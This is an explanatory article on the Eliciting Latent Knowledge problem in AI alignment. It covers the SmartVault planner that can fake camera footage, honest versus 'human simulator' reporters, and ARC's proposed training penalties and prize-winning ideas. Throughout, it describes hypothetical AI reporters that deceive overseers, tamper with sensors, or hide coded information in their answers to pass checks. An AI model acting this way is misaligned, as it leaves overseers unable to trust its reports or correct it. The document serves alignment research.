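# Eliciting latent knowledge from model-based agents: the original problem, its fit with brain-like AGI, and world models that keep learning

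## The original problem: an agent that plans with a learned predictor

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is an open problem in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems do what their developers intend. The problem is how to train an AI system to report what it knows about the world, especially when its overseers can't check the answer. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, December 2021) named the problem and set it out for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation that works on the theory of alignment. Knowledge is "latent" when it is held in a system's internal variables and shapes the outputs without appearing in them. For example, a model that predicts camera footage may have to work out what is happening behind the camera to predict the footage correctly, but it outputs only the footage.

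Parts of the problem predate the report. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had worked for years on ontology identification, which means finding how the concepts in one model of the world correspond to those in another, so that a goal stated in human concepts still means something to a machine that uses different ones. Christiano and colleagues credit that work, and ARC named the mapping between an AI's model of the world and a human's as the core difficulty when it announced the report. The report added a concrete agent to argue about and a setting in modern machine learning, where gradient descent (the standard method of adjusting a network's parameters in small steps to reduce its error) produces internal workings that nobody designed.

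### The SmartVault

The SmartVault is a building that holds a diamond. Its sensors and actuators can work together in complicated ways to stop even very sophisticated robbers. The owner can watch the room through a camera but doesn't know how to work the actuators, so an AI system operates them. The AI is a model-based agent, which means it chooses actions by using a learned model to predict their results.

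That learned model, the predictor, takes the camera footage so far and a candidate sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show if the vault carries them out. People then watch predicted videos and rate how good each outcome looks. They often can't follow the actions, but they can see whether there is a diamond on the pedestal. A second model learns to predict these ratings, so that people don't have to watch every candidate video. In the simplest version, the planner is a brute-force search that runs every action sequence through the predictor, scores each predicted video, and executes the sequence with the highest score.

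Christiano and colleagues acknowledge two simplifications. Their agent picks all its actions at once, whereas a real one would alternate between acting and observing. Its planner also has no learned parts, though a real planner would probably use learned heuristics to guide the search. Each learned part would raise the same question of what it knows. They don't think either complication changes the basic picture.

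Write x for the footage so far, a for an action sequence, y for the later footage and r(y) for the rating. The planner executes

a* = the a that maximises E[ r(y) ], with y drawn from the predictor's distribution p(y | x, a).

The diamond does not appear in this formula. Suppose a skilled robber comes, and the vault's best real defence saves the diamond nine times in ten, while a convoluted sequence of actions freezes the camera feed on an image of a diamond ninety-nine times in a hundred. The second sequence has the higher expected rating, so the planner executes it. This is sensor tampering, which means making the sensors show a good outcome regardless of what really happened. It requires no intent to deceive, since a brute-force search has no motives. A better predictor can make the problem worse, because a weak one would not have predicted that the convoluted sequence produces a clean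 picture. Rating the footage more carefully doesn't help if the fake is good enough.

Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), a popular retelling, captures the general idea but describes a slightly different agent. In its version, a thief tapes a photograph of the diamond over the camera lens, and the vault learns over many simulated robberies to let him, because the human supervisor keeps rewarding the result. That agent learns to allow tampering only if it succeeds and is rewarded during training. ARC's planner can find tampering the first time its search runs, without ever having been rewarded for it, if the predictor has learned enough about cameras and actuators to predict the result.

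Christiano and colleagues think that adding more sensors, such as cameras that watch one another or a person who walks in and checks, is sensible but insufficient. It might work in practice against a given system, but they want a method that works in the worst case, and a planner strong enough to fake one camera may be strong enough to fake several. The human inspector is a sensor too, and in the case that worries them most, the vault incapacitates the inspector and writes the report itself. They dislike the approach in principle as well, because it puts the owner in an arms race against the owner's own security system. They also don't expect everyone to refrain from building agents that execute plans no one understands if such agents work very well.

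Another approach is conceivable because the agent probably already contains the information. The predictor correctly forecast that a complicated series of events would end with a diamond on the screen. If the diamond is there because the feed was frozen, a predictor with no internal trace of the freezing would have predicted an empty pedestal. So the predictor in some sense "knows" about the tampering, and the owner could find out by asking it.

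### The reporter and its training loss

Christiano and colleagues want to be able to ask the predictor questions, so they imagine it working in two stages. It first works out what is going on, then produces a video from that. A second output branch, or "head", can be attached to the first stage. This branch, which they call the reporter, takes a question in human language and answers it from the predictor's latent state, meaning the internal variables that the first stage has computed. A real network may not divide neatly into these two stages, but one kind does, and ARC uses it whenever the argument needs precision.

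This is the variational autoencoder, a generative model that explains each observation by a vector of hidden numbers, z. Here z stands for a complete guess at what happens in the vault. The SmartVault version has three learned components with shared parameters θ:

prediction: p(z | x, a), what the model expects to happen, given the earlier footage and the actions

posterior: q(z | x, a, y), what it concludes did happen, once it also has the later footage

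observation: p(y | z), what the camera shows if z is what happened

Training minimises the usual variational loss, which bounds how improbable the model finds the real footage:

loss(θ) = KL( q(z | x, a, y) ‖ p(z | x, a) ) − E[ log p(y | z) ], with z drawn from the posterior q.

The first term measures how far the conclusion after the event departs from the expectation before it, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The second penalises explanations that fail to reproduce the footage. ARC's pseudocode draws the z in the second term from the prediction instead of the posterior, which must be a slip. The design would fail if the pseudocode were followed literally, because the posterior would then appear only in the first term, which is smallest when the posterior ignores the later footage.

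The reporter R, with its own parameters, learns on top of this. A person looks at a real episode (x, a, y), poses a question Q that seems to have an unambiguous answer, and afterwards judges what the reporter replied:

reporter loss = E[ H(x, a, y, Q, R(Q, z)) ], with z drawn from the posterior q(z | x, a, y).

H is the human judgement, zero for a good answer and positive for a bad one. The reporter receives z, but the human judge receives only the two pieces of footage, the actions, the question and the reply. All the failures described below arise because the judge doesn't see z.

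During planning, the later footage does not exist yet, so z has to be sampled from the prediction p(z | x, a), and the reporter describes a predicted future. The KL term pulls this distribution and the one inferred from the later footage together, which gives some reason to hope that a reporter trained on the inferred z will also work on the predicted z. Sampling z many times for the same plan gives many answers, and their frequencies give a probability. The planner can then discard any plan for which the reporter answers that the camera no longer shows what is in the room. How accurate the reporter remains when a search uses its answers to select plans is a separate problem.

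ARC's baseline gets trustworthy judgements by sticking to easy cases. A weak AI operates the vault, so people can follow everything it does and easily spot any tampering with the cameras. The reporter is trained on questions about these episodes, in the hope that it will keep answering honestly when the plans become too clever for people to follow. This could work because the predictor already represents what is happening, and the most natural way for the reporter to answer might be to put that into words.

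### Two reporters with the same training score

Whether the hope is justified depends on how the predictor and the human each represent the world. ARC makes the simplifying assumption that both use a Bayes net, a graph of variables in which each variable's probabilities depend on the variables with arrows pointing into it. Given the values of some variables, one can infer a joint probability distribution over the rest. In the predictor's net, one node holds the earlier video, another the action sequence, and a third the later video. The remaining nodes might stand for anything from the voltage on a wire to whether the diamond is in the room. To make a forecast, the predictor fixes the earlier video and the actions, infers everything else, and reads off the later video. The human overseer's net has different nodes, and the overseer answers questions by watching both videos, inferring the values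 of those nodes, and consulting the relevant ones.

The desired reporter is the direct translator, which computes each node of the human net from nodes in the predictor's net. In ARC's example, the human net has a node for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor has one node for every point in space, recording what is there. The translator searches these points for the diamond and sets the human node to match. If the diamond is in a robber's pack, the translator reports that, whatever the camera shows.

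The human simulator is the reporter to avoid. It takes only the earlier video, the actions and the predicted later video from the predictor's net, runs the human's inference on them, and answers from the result. In ARC's formulation, it fills in the human's nodes with what the human *would* believe after watching, whereas the direct translator fills them in with what the human *should* believe.

Let T(z) be the translation of the latent state into human nodes, I(x, a, y) the human's inference from the evidence, and ans(Q, ·) the step from node values to a reply. Then

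direct translator: R(Q, z) = ans(Q, T(z))

human simulator: R(Q, z) = ans(Q, I(x, a, y′)), where y′ is the video decoded from z.

The human who supplies the training labels computes ans(Q, I(x, a, y)). During training, z comes from the posterior, so y′ is close to y and the human simulator reproduces the labels. The direct translator reproduces them too, because the easy episodes are exactly those in which the human's conclusion is correct, so I(x, a, y) and T(z) agree on every node the question touches. Both reporters get zero loss on every item, so the data don't determine which one gradient descent will find. They give different answers only when I(x, a, y) and T(z) differ, which happens when the human has been fooled. The training set contains no such episodes because no human could have labelled them correctly.

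That assumes perfect labels. If the labellers make even one mistake that follows from how they reason, the human simulator copies it, while training penalises the direct translator for answering correctly. Christiano and colleagues mostly leave this problem aside because they see many plausible ways to reduce the error rate, and they suspect that a method that favoured the honest reporter on perfect data would tolerate a few errors.

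A small world makes the difference easier to inspect. ARC builds one out of the Game of Life, John Conway's grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed local rules. The predictor has learned the rules, and its latent state is a probability distribution P over complete histories of the grid. People in this world can't see cells. They see counts of live cells in large blocks, and they explain the counts by objects, such as a "D", which has size five and moves diagonally. (Anyone who has played with the Game of Life will recognise the glider.) Now ask for the probability that there is a D at a certain place and time. Write g for a grid history and h for a history told in terms of objects:

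direct translator: Σ P(g) · [g has the glider's cell pattern there and then], summed over g

human simulator: Σ P(g) · Σ Pr(h | counts in g) · [h has a D there and then], summed over g and h

The bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, and Pr is the human's probability. As long as only gliders produce glider-like counts, the two sums are practically equal. If a pattern of cells that no human has seen produces the same counts, the first sum drops to zero while the second stays near one, even though both use the same P, the predictor's state of knowledge. The example also supports ARC's argument about training methods that favour the simpler reporter, because the patterns can be made so large that the translator becomes the more complicated of the two reporters.

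Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that real networks are not Bayes nets, but argue that a method meant for the worst case must not fail just because a predictor happens to work in this simple way. They also suspect that messier predictors would make honest reporting harder. They admit more openly than most accounts of ELK suggest that they have no general definition of the translation T and no proof that it exists. Their intuition is that the predictor's net and the human's net both forecast well because both correspond to reality, so it should be possible to translate from one to the other through reality. This is easy to make precise in the Game of Life, but nobody has done so for a large neural network.

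Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, have since formalized the tie between the two reporters in theorems. They describe the training environment as a causal influence diagram, which is a causal graph with added nodes for the agent's decisions and rewards. The reward can depend only on variables that the developers observe. An answer counts as honest if it gives the value that is most probable under the agent's own model of the world, given what the agent observes, so an agent with a poor model can be honest but wrong. They call their counterpart of the human simulator the "evaluation simulator", since the grader need not be a person.

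An agent is robustly capable if it acts optimally under the training reward however the environment shifts. One theorem says that if graders err during training in a way the agent can learn, every robustly capable agent ends up as the evaluation simulator. The other covers graders who make no errors in training but err in some situation outside it. In that case, a training strategy that is indifferent between robustly capable agents *may* produce the evaluation simulator.

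The title is stronger than the result. The second theorem gives no probability for the bad outcome, and it applies only to strategies with no preference among equally capable agents. It does not cover a strategy that also inspects how the reporter computes its answers. Christiano and colleagues had already concluded that training must use something beyond behaviour, such as a regularizer, which is a penalty that favours one of several models that fit the data equally well. The theorems also leave out the difficulty that I and T add, because Friedl and colleagues assume that the agent and the developers share one set of variables. The tie therefore arises even when there is nothing to translate.

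### The formal statement, and what counts as knowing

ARC's general formulation drops the vault. It starts from an "unaligned benchmark": an architecture M with parameters θ, a loss function ℒ, and an optimisation algorithm that finds a parameter setting θ* with low loss. The loss might come from predicting video, labelling images or acting in an environment for reward. A solution to ELK then has to supply

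- a modified architecture M⁺, which has the same inputs and outputs as M but can, after producing all its other outputs, answer a question Q in natural language;
- a modified training procedure for M⁺ that uses a similar amount of computation, either by training on a new loss from the start or by finding θ* first and fine-tuning from there.

The trained M⁺ must run in about the same time as the benchmark and do about as well on ℒ when nobody asks it anything. Whenever it gives an answer A, there must be no other answer A′ that it unambiguously "knows" to be better. The conditions on running time and performance matter because an honest system that is far more expensive than a dishonest one will lose out to it. The problem statement also refers to a single, finished parameter setting. ARC deliberately set aside the older question of what happens to goals and translations while an agent is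 still learning.

Nearly all the weight rests on "knows", for which ARC offers no definition. Christiano and colleagues expect to get one only along with a solution, and until then they let human judgement decide. They do give seven informal tests. If a model answers A when A′ was right, and the case passes all seven, they take that as compelling evidence that the model knew better:

1. The question is plainly about something in the world, Z, both in this case and in the relevant training examples.
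2. A and A′ are very different answers.
3. Z has observable effects, and humans roughly understand them.
4. The AI understands how people use the words involved, and answers correctly in cases where humans can estimate Z themselves.
5. Z matters for the original loss: had Z been different, different outputs would have been best.
6. Some feature of the model's computation tracks Z reliably, and the loss is lower *because* it does.
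7. On this particular input, the model's outputs score much better in the real world, where A′ is right, than they would in a world where A was right, thanks to that same feature.

The first four tests establish that the question is fair. Under the last three, the predictor knows a fact if representing that fact is part of how it gets its predictions right. A vault seems to clearly pass these tests if it swaps the diamond for a convincing fake, correctly forecasts the resulting footage and then reports that the diamond hasn't moved.

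This also limits what even a perfect direct translator could report. In *Is ELK enough?*, a write-up of joint work with Alex Flint, John Wentworth and Rob Miles, Adam Shimi (2022) describes a "lazy" predictor. If a plan permanently replaces every sensor feed with the footage an undisturbed vault would have produced, the real diamond no longer affects anything the predictor must forecast, while the fictitious diamond in the feed behaves just as the real one would have. To save computation, the predictor could stop tracking the real diamond and reuse its diamond variable for the fictitious one. The direct translator, reading that variable faithfully, would report that the diamond is in the vault even as a thief carries it off. By ARC's fifth test, this is not a failure of elicitation, because the predictor has no latent knowledge of where the real diamond is, but the owner still gets a false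 answer to a question about a physical object.

The owner can still ask about tampering. That should get a true answer, because the shortcut works only if the predictor represents that the feeds are fake and will stay fake. Shimi then constructs a case in which this question may fail too. Suppose the plan builds a successor AI that is smarter than the predictor. The predictor can foresee that the successor will keep the picture intact but not how, much as one can foresee losing at chess to Magnus Carlsen without foreseeing the moves. The predictor may not represent whether the successor will tamper, so the owner would have to ask whether the plan creates something that *could* tamper. Shimi doesn't claim that such predictors are likely. The worry is that there may always be another question to ask.

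A commenter on the post objected that a system can't exploit facts it doesn't know. Shimi replied that the planner and predictor are separate in ARC's agent, so a planner might act on information the predictor has discarded. This is a real worry if the planner is learned, but seems minor if it uses brute-force search, since such a planner holds no knowledge of its own. The commenter preferred a design in which the predictor, planner and reporter are small heads on one large shared trunk, so that the reporter can access almost anything the planner uses. Shimi accepted this and restated the result as applying to reporters without access to the planner. Any attempt to apply ELK to another kind of agent therefore makes a substantive assumption about where the system keeps its knowledge and which of its parts a reporter can read.

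### Which questions, and which systems

*Prizes for ELK proposals*, ARC's call for solutions that followed the report, limits the goal to honest answers to "straightforward" questions, where the right answer is unambiguous and the model knows it. The report calls this narrow elicitation. A method should answer honestly when a thief has quickly swapped the diamond for a fake, but it has not failed if it gives a strange answer when someone has replaced the diamond's carbon atoms one by one over many years.

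The line falls between the ordinary causes of what the camera shows and any other causes that would produce the same footage. In ARC's example, someone asks whether this is the chair they sat on a minute ago. If nothing has happened to the chair, the AI should say yes, even if it represents the world as constantly changing physical fields. If somebody has replaced the chair with a lookalike, the AI would be flatly wrong to say that the chair looks the same because it has just been standing there. The AI does not need to explain how the swap worked. ARC would accept an answer that it happened by chance or in a way the questioner cannot understand, as long as the answer rules out the ordinary explanation.

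Other cases are out of scope. If tiny machines in someone's neurons tilt a "random" choice of number towards seven, a solution need not report it, since people have no explanation for such choices beyond randomness. But if the same machines made a person say that Paris is the capital of France, a solution has to recognise that it would be false to claim he said it because he learned it at school. An advertisement that subtly changes someone's values over five years is also out of scope, and ARC hopes to deal with such manipulation by other means. Christiano and colleagues think there is a good chance that narrow answers suffice for safety, because people who are alive, well and undeceived can work out the harder questions later. The problem itself does not depend on this conjecture.

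"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" focuses on a generative model because it is the cleanest and simplest case, but says that the problem statement carries over "almost verbatim" to model-free reinforcement learning agents, which learn what to do from reward without an explicit predictor to plan with. The same is true of any other system trained by gradient descent that has picked up some knowledge that helps it achieve a low loss.

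ARC intended to use ELK just as broadly. According to a reply to the forum question *How is ARC planning to use ELK?*, ARC hoped to train AI systems on how much their overseers like the actions they propose, with ELK supplying the facts that the overseers lack. The reply adds that the same difficulty would arise if one trained a system to evaluate actions and then searched for actions it rates highly. ELK therefore doesn't assume a planner. The SmartVault's planner makes the danger easier to see and gives the reporter a tidy latent state to read, but a system without a planner can also have knowledge that its outputs don't reveal.

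A predictor trained by gradient descent might still do learning of its own, for example by building a special-purpose model of some part of the world in the middle of a forecast. The facts would then be in the inner model, where a reporter trained on the outer one may not find them. Christiano and colleagues treat this as a second difficulty alongside ontology identification, and put off most of the work on it. They estimated that ontology identification, the part they concentrated on, could be 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty of ELK.

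## Training strategies meant to favour the honest reporter

On easy episodes, the direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers and get the same score, so training does not favour the honest direct translator. Developers can try to change this by training on episodes where the human simulator answers wrongly and somebody knows the right answer. They can also add a regularizer that penalises the human simulator for how it works, even when its answers are correct.

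Christiano and colleagues test both kinds of idea in a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a training strategy. The breaker describes a predictor that could exist, and a bad reporter that the strategy would select for it. If the builder can't find a flaw in this story, the builder has to start again. The breaker doesn't have to show that the story is likely, so a counterexample shows that a strategy can fail, but not how often it would fail on the networks people actually train. ARC accepts such a harsh standard because a method that works on human-level AI might stop working soon afterwards, leaving little time to find another. The game also lets researchers try many strategies on paper in the time one experiment takes.

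### Better training data

The baseline trains only on episodes that people can follow. To go further, a trusted person could operate the vault by hand and try to fool a second person who is watching. The operator would answer the training questions, because they know the purpose of the plan. Suppose the camera has a hundred software vulnerabilities that a person could find. The operator thinks of three and builds a plan around one of them. The observer thinks of three others, finds no sign of them, and wrongly concludes that nobody touched the camera. A reporter that simulates the observer would make the same mistake, but the direct translator would answer correctly.

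A more thorough simulator gets round this by checking all hundred vulnerabilities, still using human concepts. In ARC's scenario, it finds the operator's trick whenever the predictor does, and if the predictor misses the trick, the direct translator gives the wrong answer too. So no training episode favours the translator. The two reporters give different answers only later, when the planner finds an attack that human concepts don't cover, such as corrupting the camera's memory through a property of transistors that no human understands.

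People could also learn more about the world before they label anything. Several proposals aim to let AI systems help with this safely, including debate (AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge) and iterated amplification (a person answers hard questions by handing parts of them to AI assistants). These proposals rely on breaking a hard task into pieces small enough for people to check. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that these methods work perfectly, so that honest assistants teach the operator as much as the budget allows.

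The problem is that overseers have a limited budget for learning what the predictor knows. The predictor learned through gradient descent, while people would learn through something like science, which could take more resources. ARC's example is a future version of AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Training a model that can also explain why a protein folds as it does might take far more resources than training one that only predicts the fold. A solution to ELK has to use about the same resources as the unaligned benchmark, so the predictor may know things that its overseers can't learn within that budget. Training can then produce a reporter that simulates the best-informed humans the budget could have produced, and this reporter would miss any tampering that those humans would miss. From here on, "human simulator" includes this stronger version.

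Imitative generalization tries to close the gap by giving people the results of gradient descent directly. It considers a space of possible changes c to the human model of the world, and trains a function that predicts how a person with AI assistance would forecast after adopting each change. It then searches for the best one:

c* = the c that maximises log P(c) + Σ log P(y | x, a, c), summed over the training episodes.

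The human assigns both probabilities. The first term penalises changes that people initially find implausible, and the second rewards accurate forecasts of the footage. The operator would adopt c*, run the vault with the improved model, and answer questions about what happened.

This works if c* adds a theory of transistors and leaves the human ideas of diamonds and robbers unchanged. In the worst case, the best model does not contain those ideas, or keeps the words but changes what they refer to. A person who adopted it could predict every pixel and still not know whether the diamond is in the room. Christiano and colleagues compare this to aliens giving us the code of the simulation we live in. By watching it run, people might eventually see which parts of the code correspond to tables and chairs, and the right answer might seem obvious once they had it. But ARC could not describe how people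 would recognise the right correspondence for an arbitrary model. If they searched only for one that gave believable answers, they might find the human simulator again.

All of these strategies also need very accurate labels, because the human simulator can copy any systematic mistake. With a billion training examples, the error rate might have to be as low as one in a billion. ARC suggests counting an answer as wrong only if another answer is unambiguously better, and training an AI critic to point out how a labeller might be mistaken. Developers could also recheck or discard the few training examples that most influence the reporter's answers in disputed cases. Even with perfect labels, the human simulator would fit the training data as well as the honest reporter does, which is why ARC turned to regularizers.

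### Penalties on how the reporter works

Each regularizer adds a term to the reporter's training loss:

total loss = question-answering loss + λ · penalty,

where λ sets how much the penalty counts. With error-free data, both reporters have a question-answering loss of zero, so the one with the smaller penalty wins. The builder has to find a quantity that is always smaller for the direct translator.

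The simplest strategy is to penalise the reporter's complexity, measured for example by the sum of the squares of its parameters. This is meant to favour the translator, which only has to specify where each human concept is found in the predictor, while the human simulator has to contain an entire model of how people reason about the world. Developers could increase this difference in complexity by training a separate reporter for a single question, such as where the diamonds are. The translator would then need to locate only one concept, but the simulator would still need the whole human model.

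The counterexample is a very large predictor. The simulator's size depends only on the human model, so it stays fixed as the predictor grows. The translator may have to grow with the predictor, and Christiano and colleagues see no obvious limit to this growth. If the predictor describes a room in terms of fields, the translator has to turn fields into atoms, atoms into molecules and molecules into solid objects before it can count the people. In ARC's Game of Life example, the translator has to store the full cell pattern of each object, so its length grows in proportion to the number of cells, while the human's rules for how the objects behave grow more slowly.

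In practice the simulator may be even simpler, because people appear in the footage and the predictor already needs a good model of them, which the reporter could reuse. ARC treats this as a secondary issue. Even if developers prevented this reuse, training could still produce a reporter that modelled people on its own, and that reporter could still be simpler than the translator.

Penalising **computation time** gives the translator a better chance. To answer even one question, the simulator has to work out what a human would infer from the whole video, while the translator can look up what the predictor has already inferred. A huge predictor is a problem here too, because if it has 10¹³ nodes, almost any lookup may involve a great many of them. But a larger predictor has done more inference that the translator can reuse, so the time the translator saves may grow along with the time its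 lookups take.

ARC's counterexample is that the inference problems in the training data may be too easy for this to matter. Some problems, such as working out the contents of an encrypted message, are practically impossible for any simulator of human reasoning, but they are just as impossible for the predictor, so they don't help the translator. Developers would need problems that are very hard to solve from the video but easy for a system that has tracked what really happened. ARC could not rule out somebody building such a dataset, and found this counterexample less convincing than the earlier ones.

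Another penalty uses the order in which the predictor computes things. The human simulator needs the predicted video, which the predictor computes last, while the translator reads variables computed earlier, such as the position of the diamond. The penalty could therefore count all the computation behind every variable the reporter reads, as well as the reporter's own computation. In the variational autoencoder from the previous section, the reporter would receive the random noise from which the predictor generates z and would have to recompute any part of z it needs.

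Suppose a robber puts a fake screen in front of the camera and steals the diamond, and much later the screen rips. The translator can answer "no, the diamond is gone" as soon as it has computed the theft, but the simulator also has to compute whether the screen will rip, because that determines what the human will believe.

What the human will believe can also be settled before the theft. A careful robber might first alter the camera so that it will show a safe diamond whatever happens, and steal the diamond only if the alteration succeeds. A reporter can then save time by answering "the diamond is safe" as soon as it can establish either that the diamond is safe or that the human will think so. If this shortcut ever saves time on the training data, the penalty favours it, and the shortcut gives false answers in exactly the cases where the tampering fools the human.

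Another strategy, based on **specificity**, is to penalise reporters that work with many predictors. The translator depends on the internal layout of one predictor. For example, it might check for a diamond by testing whether node 38 equals node 187, which would produce gibberish in a predictor with a different layout. The human simulator needs only the videos, so it works with almost any predictor.

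To estimate how many there are, ARC searches for a simpler predictor that would do just as well. Let C(θ′) measure how implausible a human finds the reporter's answers when it is attached to a predictor with parameters θ′ and asked about videos that this predictor imagines. Let θ be the real predictor and θ_R the reporter's own parameters. Then

L(θ′) = C(θ′) + ‖θ′‖²

penalty = L(θ) − min L(θ′) + ‖θ_R‖²,

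with the minimum taken over all alternative predictors θ′. If a much simpler predictor would suit the reporter equally well, the minimum is low and the penalty is high. A translator's parameters already say a lot about how the predictor must be built, so there is less room for a simpler alternative. They do double duty, in effect, because they describe the predictor as well as the translation.

A reporter can get around this penalty by storing a description of the real predictor. Before it answers, it spot-checks the predictor against the description. If they match, it simulates a human, and otherwise it answers with nonsense. This reporter works with only one predictor, so it looks as specific as possible. Storing the description makes the reporter more complex, but the description can be short even when the predictor is enormous. The laws of physics, for example, are brief but apply to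 every atom in a room. A real predictor would also need to store what rooms and people are usually like at the start of an episode, which can't be described briefly. ARC doubts that this extra information is enough to make the penalty work, but doesn't regard the question as settled.

### Strange correlations

Every check so far looks at one episode at a time. A human simulator gives a believable account of each episode, but nothing forces these accounts to be consistent with each other. A person who compared many of them might notice, for example, that in two nearly identical episodes the reporter mentions tampering only in the one where the human could see it.

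Christiano and colleagues consider a subtler case, in which a robber will take the diamond unless the vault stops him. In some episodes, the vault has a 1% chance of stopping him and a 1% chance of tampering with the sensors so that nothing seems to have happened. The diamond therefore looks safe in about 2% of these episodes.

Some action sequences have a harmless-looking property X, such as reading the same memory location again and again. In fact this corrupts nearby memory and is the first step towards taking over the camera. The predictor represents this, so given X it puts the chance of tampering at 49%. The human can see that X is present but sees no significance in it, and still puts the chance at 1%. The probability that the diamond looks safe, given X, is then

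for the predictor: 49% + 1% ≈ 50%

for the human: 1% + 1% ≈ 2%.

The human simulator takes its videos from the predictor, so the diamond looks safe in half of the episodes with X. It then applies the human's reasoning to each video. To the human, tampering and a successful defence were equally likely beforehand, so each gets about half of the credit. The human also sees no need to assume both, since either one is enough to explain the picture. The direct translator simply reports what the predictor has inferred. Over all episodes with X, the two reporters give these answers:

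| Reporter | Tampering | Diamond safe | Both | Both, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human simulator | 25% | 25% | 0.5% | 6% |
| Direct translator | 49% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

(ARC's 0.5% for the human simulator seems slightly too high. If the human treats the two 1% chances as independent, the figure comes to about 0.25%. Either is far below 6%.)

In episodes with X where the diamond looks safe, the translator reports tampering roughly 49 times out of 50, while the simulator reports it about half the time. A person can't tell from this alone which is right, but the pattern in the simulator's answers distinguishes it from the translator. X makes the diamond look safe far more often than people expected, so it must help with either tampering or defence. If it helps with one of them, that one should become more common and the other should stay as common as before. In the simulator's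 answers, both become more common, and they almost never occur together. ARC's regularizer would collect the reporter's answers about X, tampering, safety and appearance over many episodes. These answers show whether the human has over- or underestimated how often the diamond looks safe, and so which kind of correlation to penalise.

A reporter can pass this test without translating anything. It starts from the human simulator's answers, looks for pairs of facts whose correlation would seem suspicious, and adjusts the answers until the correlation disappears. The right adjustment depends on where the human's expectations about the footage are wrong. A model only slightly better than the human's might reveal those mistakes, without many runs of the full predictor. In ARC's example, the human model has size N, the intermediate model 2N and the predictor 10¹² × N. The reporter could run the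 intermediate model many times and still use less computation than the translator.

ARC nevertheless considers its argument "very far from watertight". It draws an analogy with a result from complexity theory, which shows that a weak examiner can verify far more by questioning two powerful witnesses separately than by questioning only one, as long as neither knows what the other was asked. This is because inventing a story that holds up under both interrogations can be extremely hard. A reporter that doesn't know which other episodes its answers will be compared with is in a similar position.

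Christiano and colleagues also thought a penalty could be useful even if it only partly worked. If the fastest reporter contains a translator alongside shortcuts that sometimes fail, developers could use imitative generalization to learn the parts separately, then keep only the translator. They thought it plausible that better regularizers would produce such a reporter, but put the chance below 50%.

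### The proposals that won prizes

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for strategies that could withstand the objections it had already published. A proposal could win even if ARC then found a new counterexample to it. According to ARC's *ELK prize results*, it received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000 in total, with 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000. Most entrants proposed approaches that ARC had also considered.

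The largest group of prize-winning proposals asks for answers that are **useful to a second AI** with limited computation, typically for reconstructing the predictor's internal state. They ask for usefulness because a human simulator can exploit a simpler reward for answers that vary more. That reward is meant to favour the translator, whose answers differ between two episodes with the same footage if the diamond is safe in only one of them. A human simulator would normally give the same answers for both, but it can vary them by using the predictor's latent state as a source of random numbers to choose among scenarios that fit the footage.

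A reporter can pass on such information without telling the truth, by hiding a code in its choice of words or in arbitrary answers to questions that humans can't check. Entrants responded by allowing only a few possible answers to each question and requiring the answers to be consistent with one another. In ARC's harder counterexample, the reporter hides the code in its answers about facts that the footage leaves open, such as, in an extreme case, what is happening on the far side of the Moon. Developers can leave out such irrelevant questions, but the footage may also leave open relevant facts, such as whether anybody tampered with the camera.

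Sam Marks proposed that a reporter's answers should be **continuous**, meaning they should change only slightly when the world changes slightly. In a series of robberies, for example, the robbers might put up a fake screen in front of the camera in one second, then half a second, then a quarter, and so on. At the tenth attempt, the screen goes up between two frames, so the human doesn't see it happen. The translator's answers barely change from the ninth attempt to the tenth, but the human simulator switches from "the diamond is gone" to "the diamond is safe".

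Developers would struggle to measure a slight change in the world, because they have only the predictor's internal variables. If the predictor stores its beliefs as sentences, inserting the word "not" barely changes the variables but can represent a big change in the world. The translator's answers would then seem to change more abruptly than the simulator's. Developers could try to train a predictor whose variables change more smoothly, but the world itself isn't always smooth. A small change in a ball's momentum can put it in a completely different place a few seconds later. The Alignment Research Center found no definition of continuity that avoided these problems.

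Several other winning proposals limited how much of the predictor the reporter could read, hoping to give it access to variables about the diamond but not the footage. If the reporter chooses which variables to read, the careful robber from the downstream example is a counterexample. If developers fix the variables in advance, the translator can't find the facts it needs when the predictor stores them wherever there is room. Giving each reporter a random selection of variables fails if the simulator needs far fewer than the translator, because almost any selection that is enough for the translator is then also enough for the simulator.

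Adam Jermyn and Nicholas Schiefer, and an entrant called "P", proposed **compression**. A separate model would compress the predictor's state into a short summary from which a reporter could still answer a long list of questions, but nobody could reconstruct the footage, so the human simulator would lose its input. ARC replied that the compressing model could do the human simulation itself and store only what a human would believe. That summary would be shorter than an honest one because it could leave out everything that means nothing to humans. ARC was unsure whether this is computationally feasible, since the obvious method has to list every possible world. It expected the best compressor to translate in some places and simulate in others.

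Abram Demski's proposal used the reporter to define **causal interventions** on the predictor. After the reporter has answered some questions about an episode, somebody chooses a different answer to one of them, such as that the diamond is in the robber's pack. The procedure then

1. finds the smallest change to the predictor's state that makes the reporter give the chosen answer;
2. recomputes everything in the predictor that depends on the changed part;
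3. asks the reporter more questions, and has a person judge whether the new answers make sense together.

If the reporter reads the variables that represent the diamond itself, changing them to move the diamond should have sensible effects elsewhere in the model. A human simulator reads only the footage, which comes last in the causal chain, so changing the footage to alter its answer should leave the earlier causes unchanged.

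ARC's counterexample to this proposal is a reporter that always inspects one fixed part of the predictor's state, the "signal". While the signal looks normal, the reporter simulates a human. If something has altered the signal, the reporter decodes the alteration as a supposition and simulates a human who assumes it is true. Writing a short code into the signal is a much smaller change than moving a diamond in the predictor's world, so the search for the smallest change finds the code. The reporter's later answers are all consistent with one another, so it passes, even though the predictor's account of the vault hasn't changed. The proposal would be stronger if every answer depended on a known, fixed set of variables, but ARC doesn't think one can assume that.

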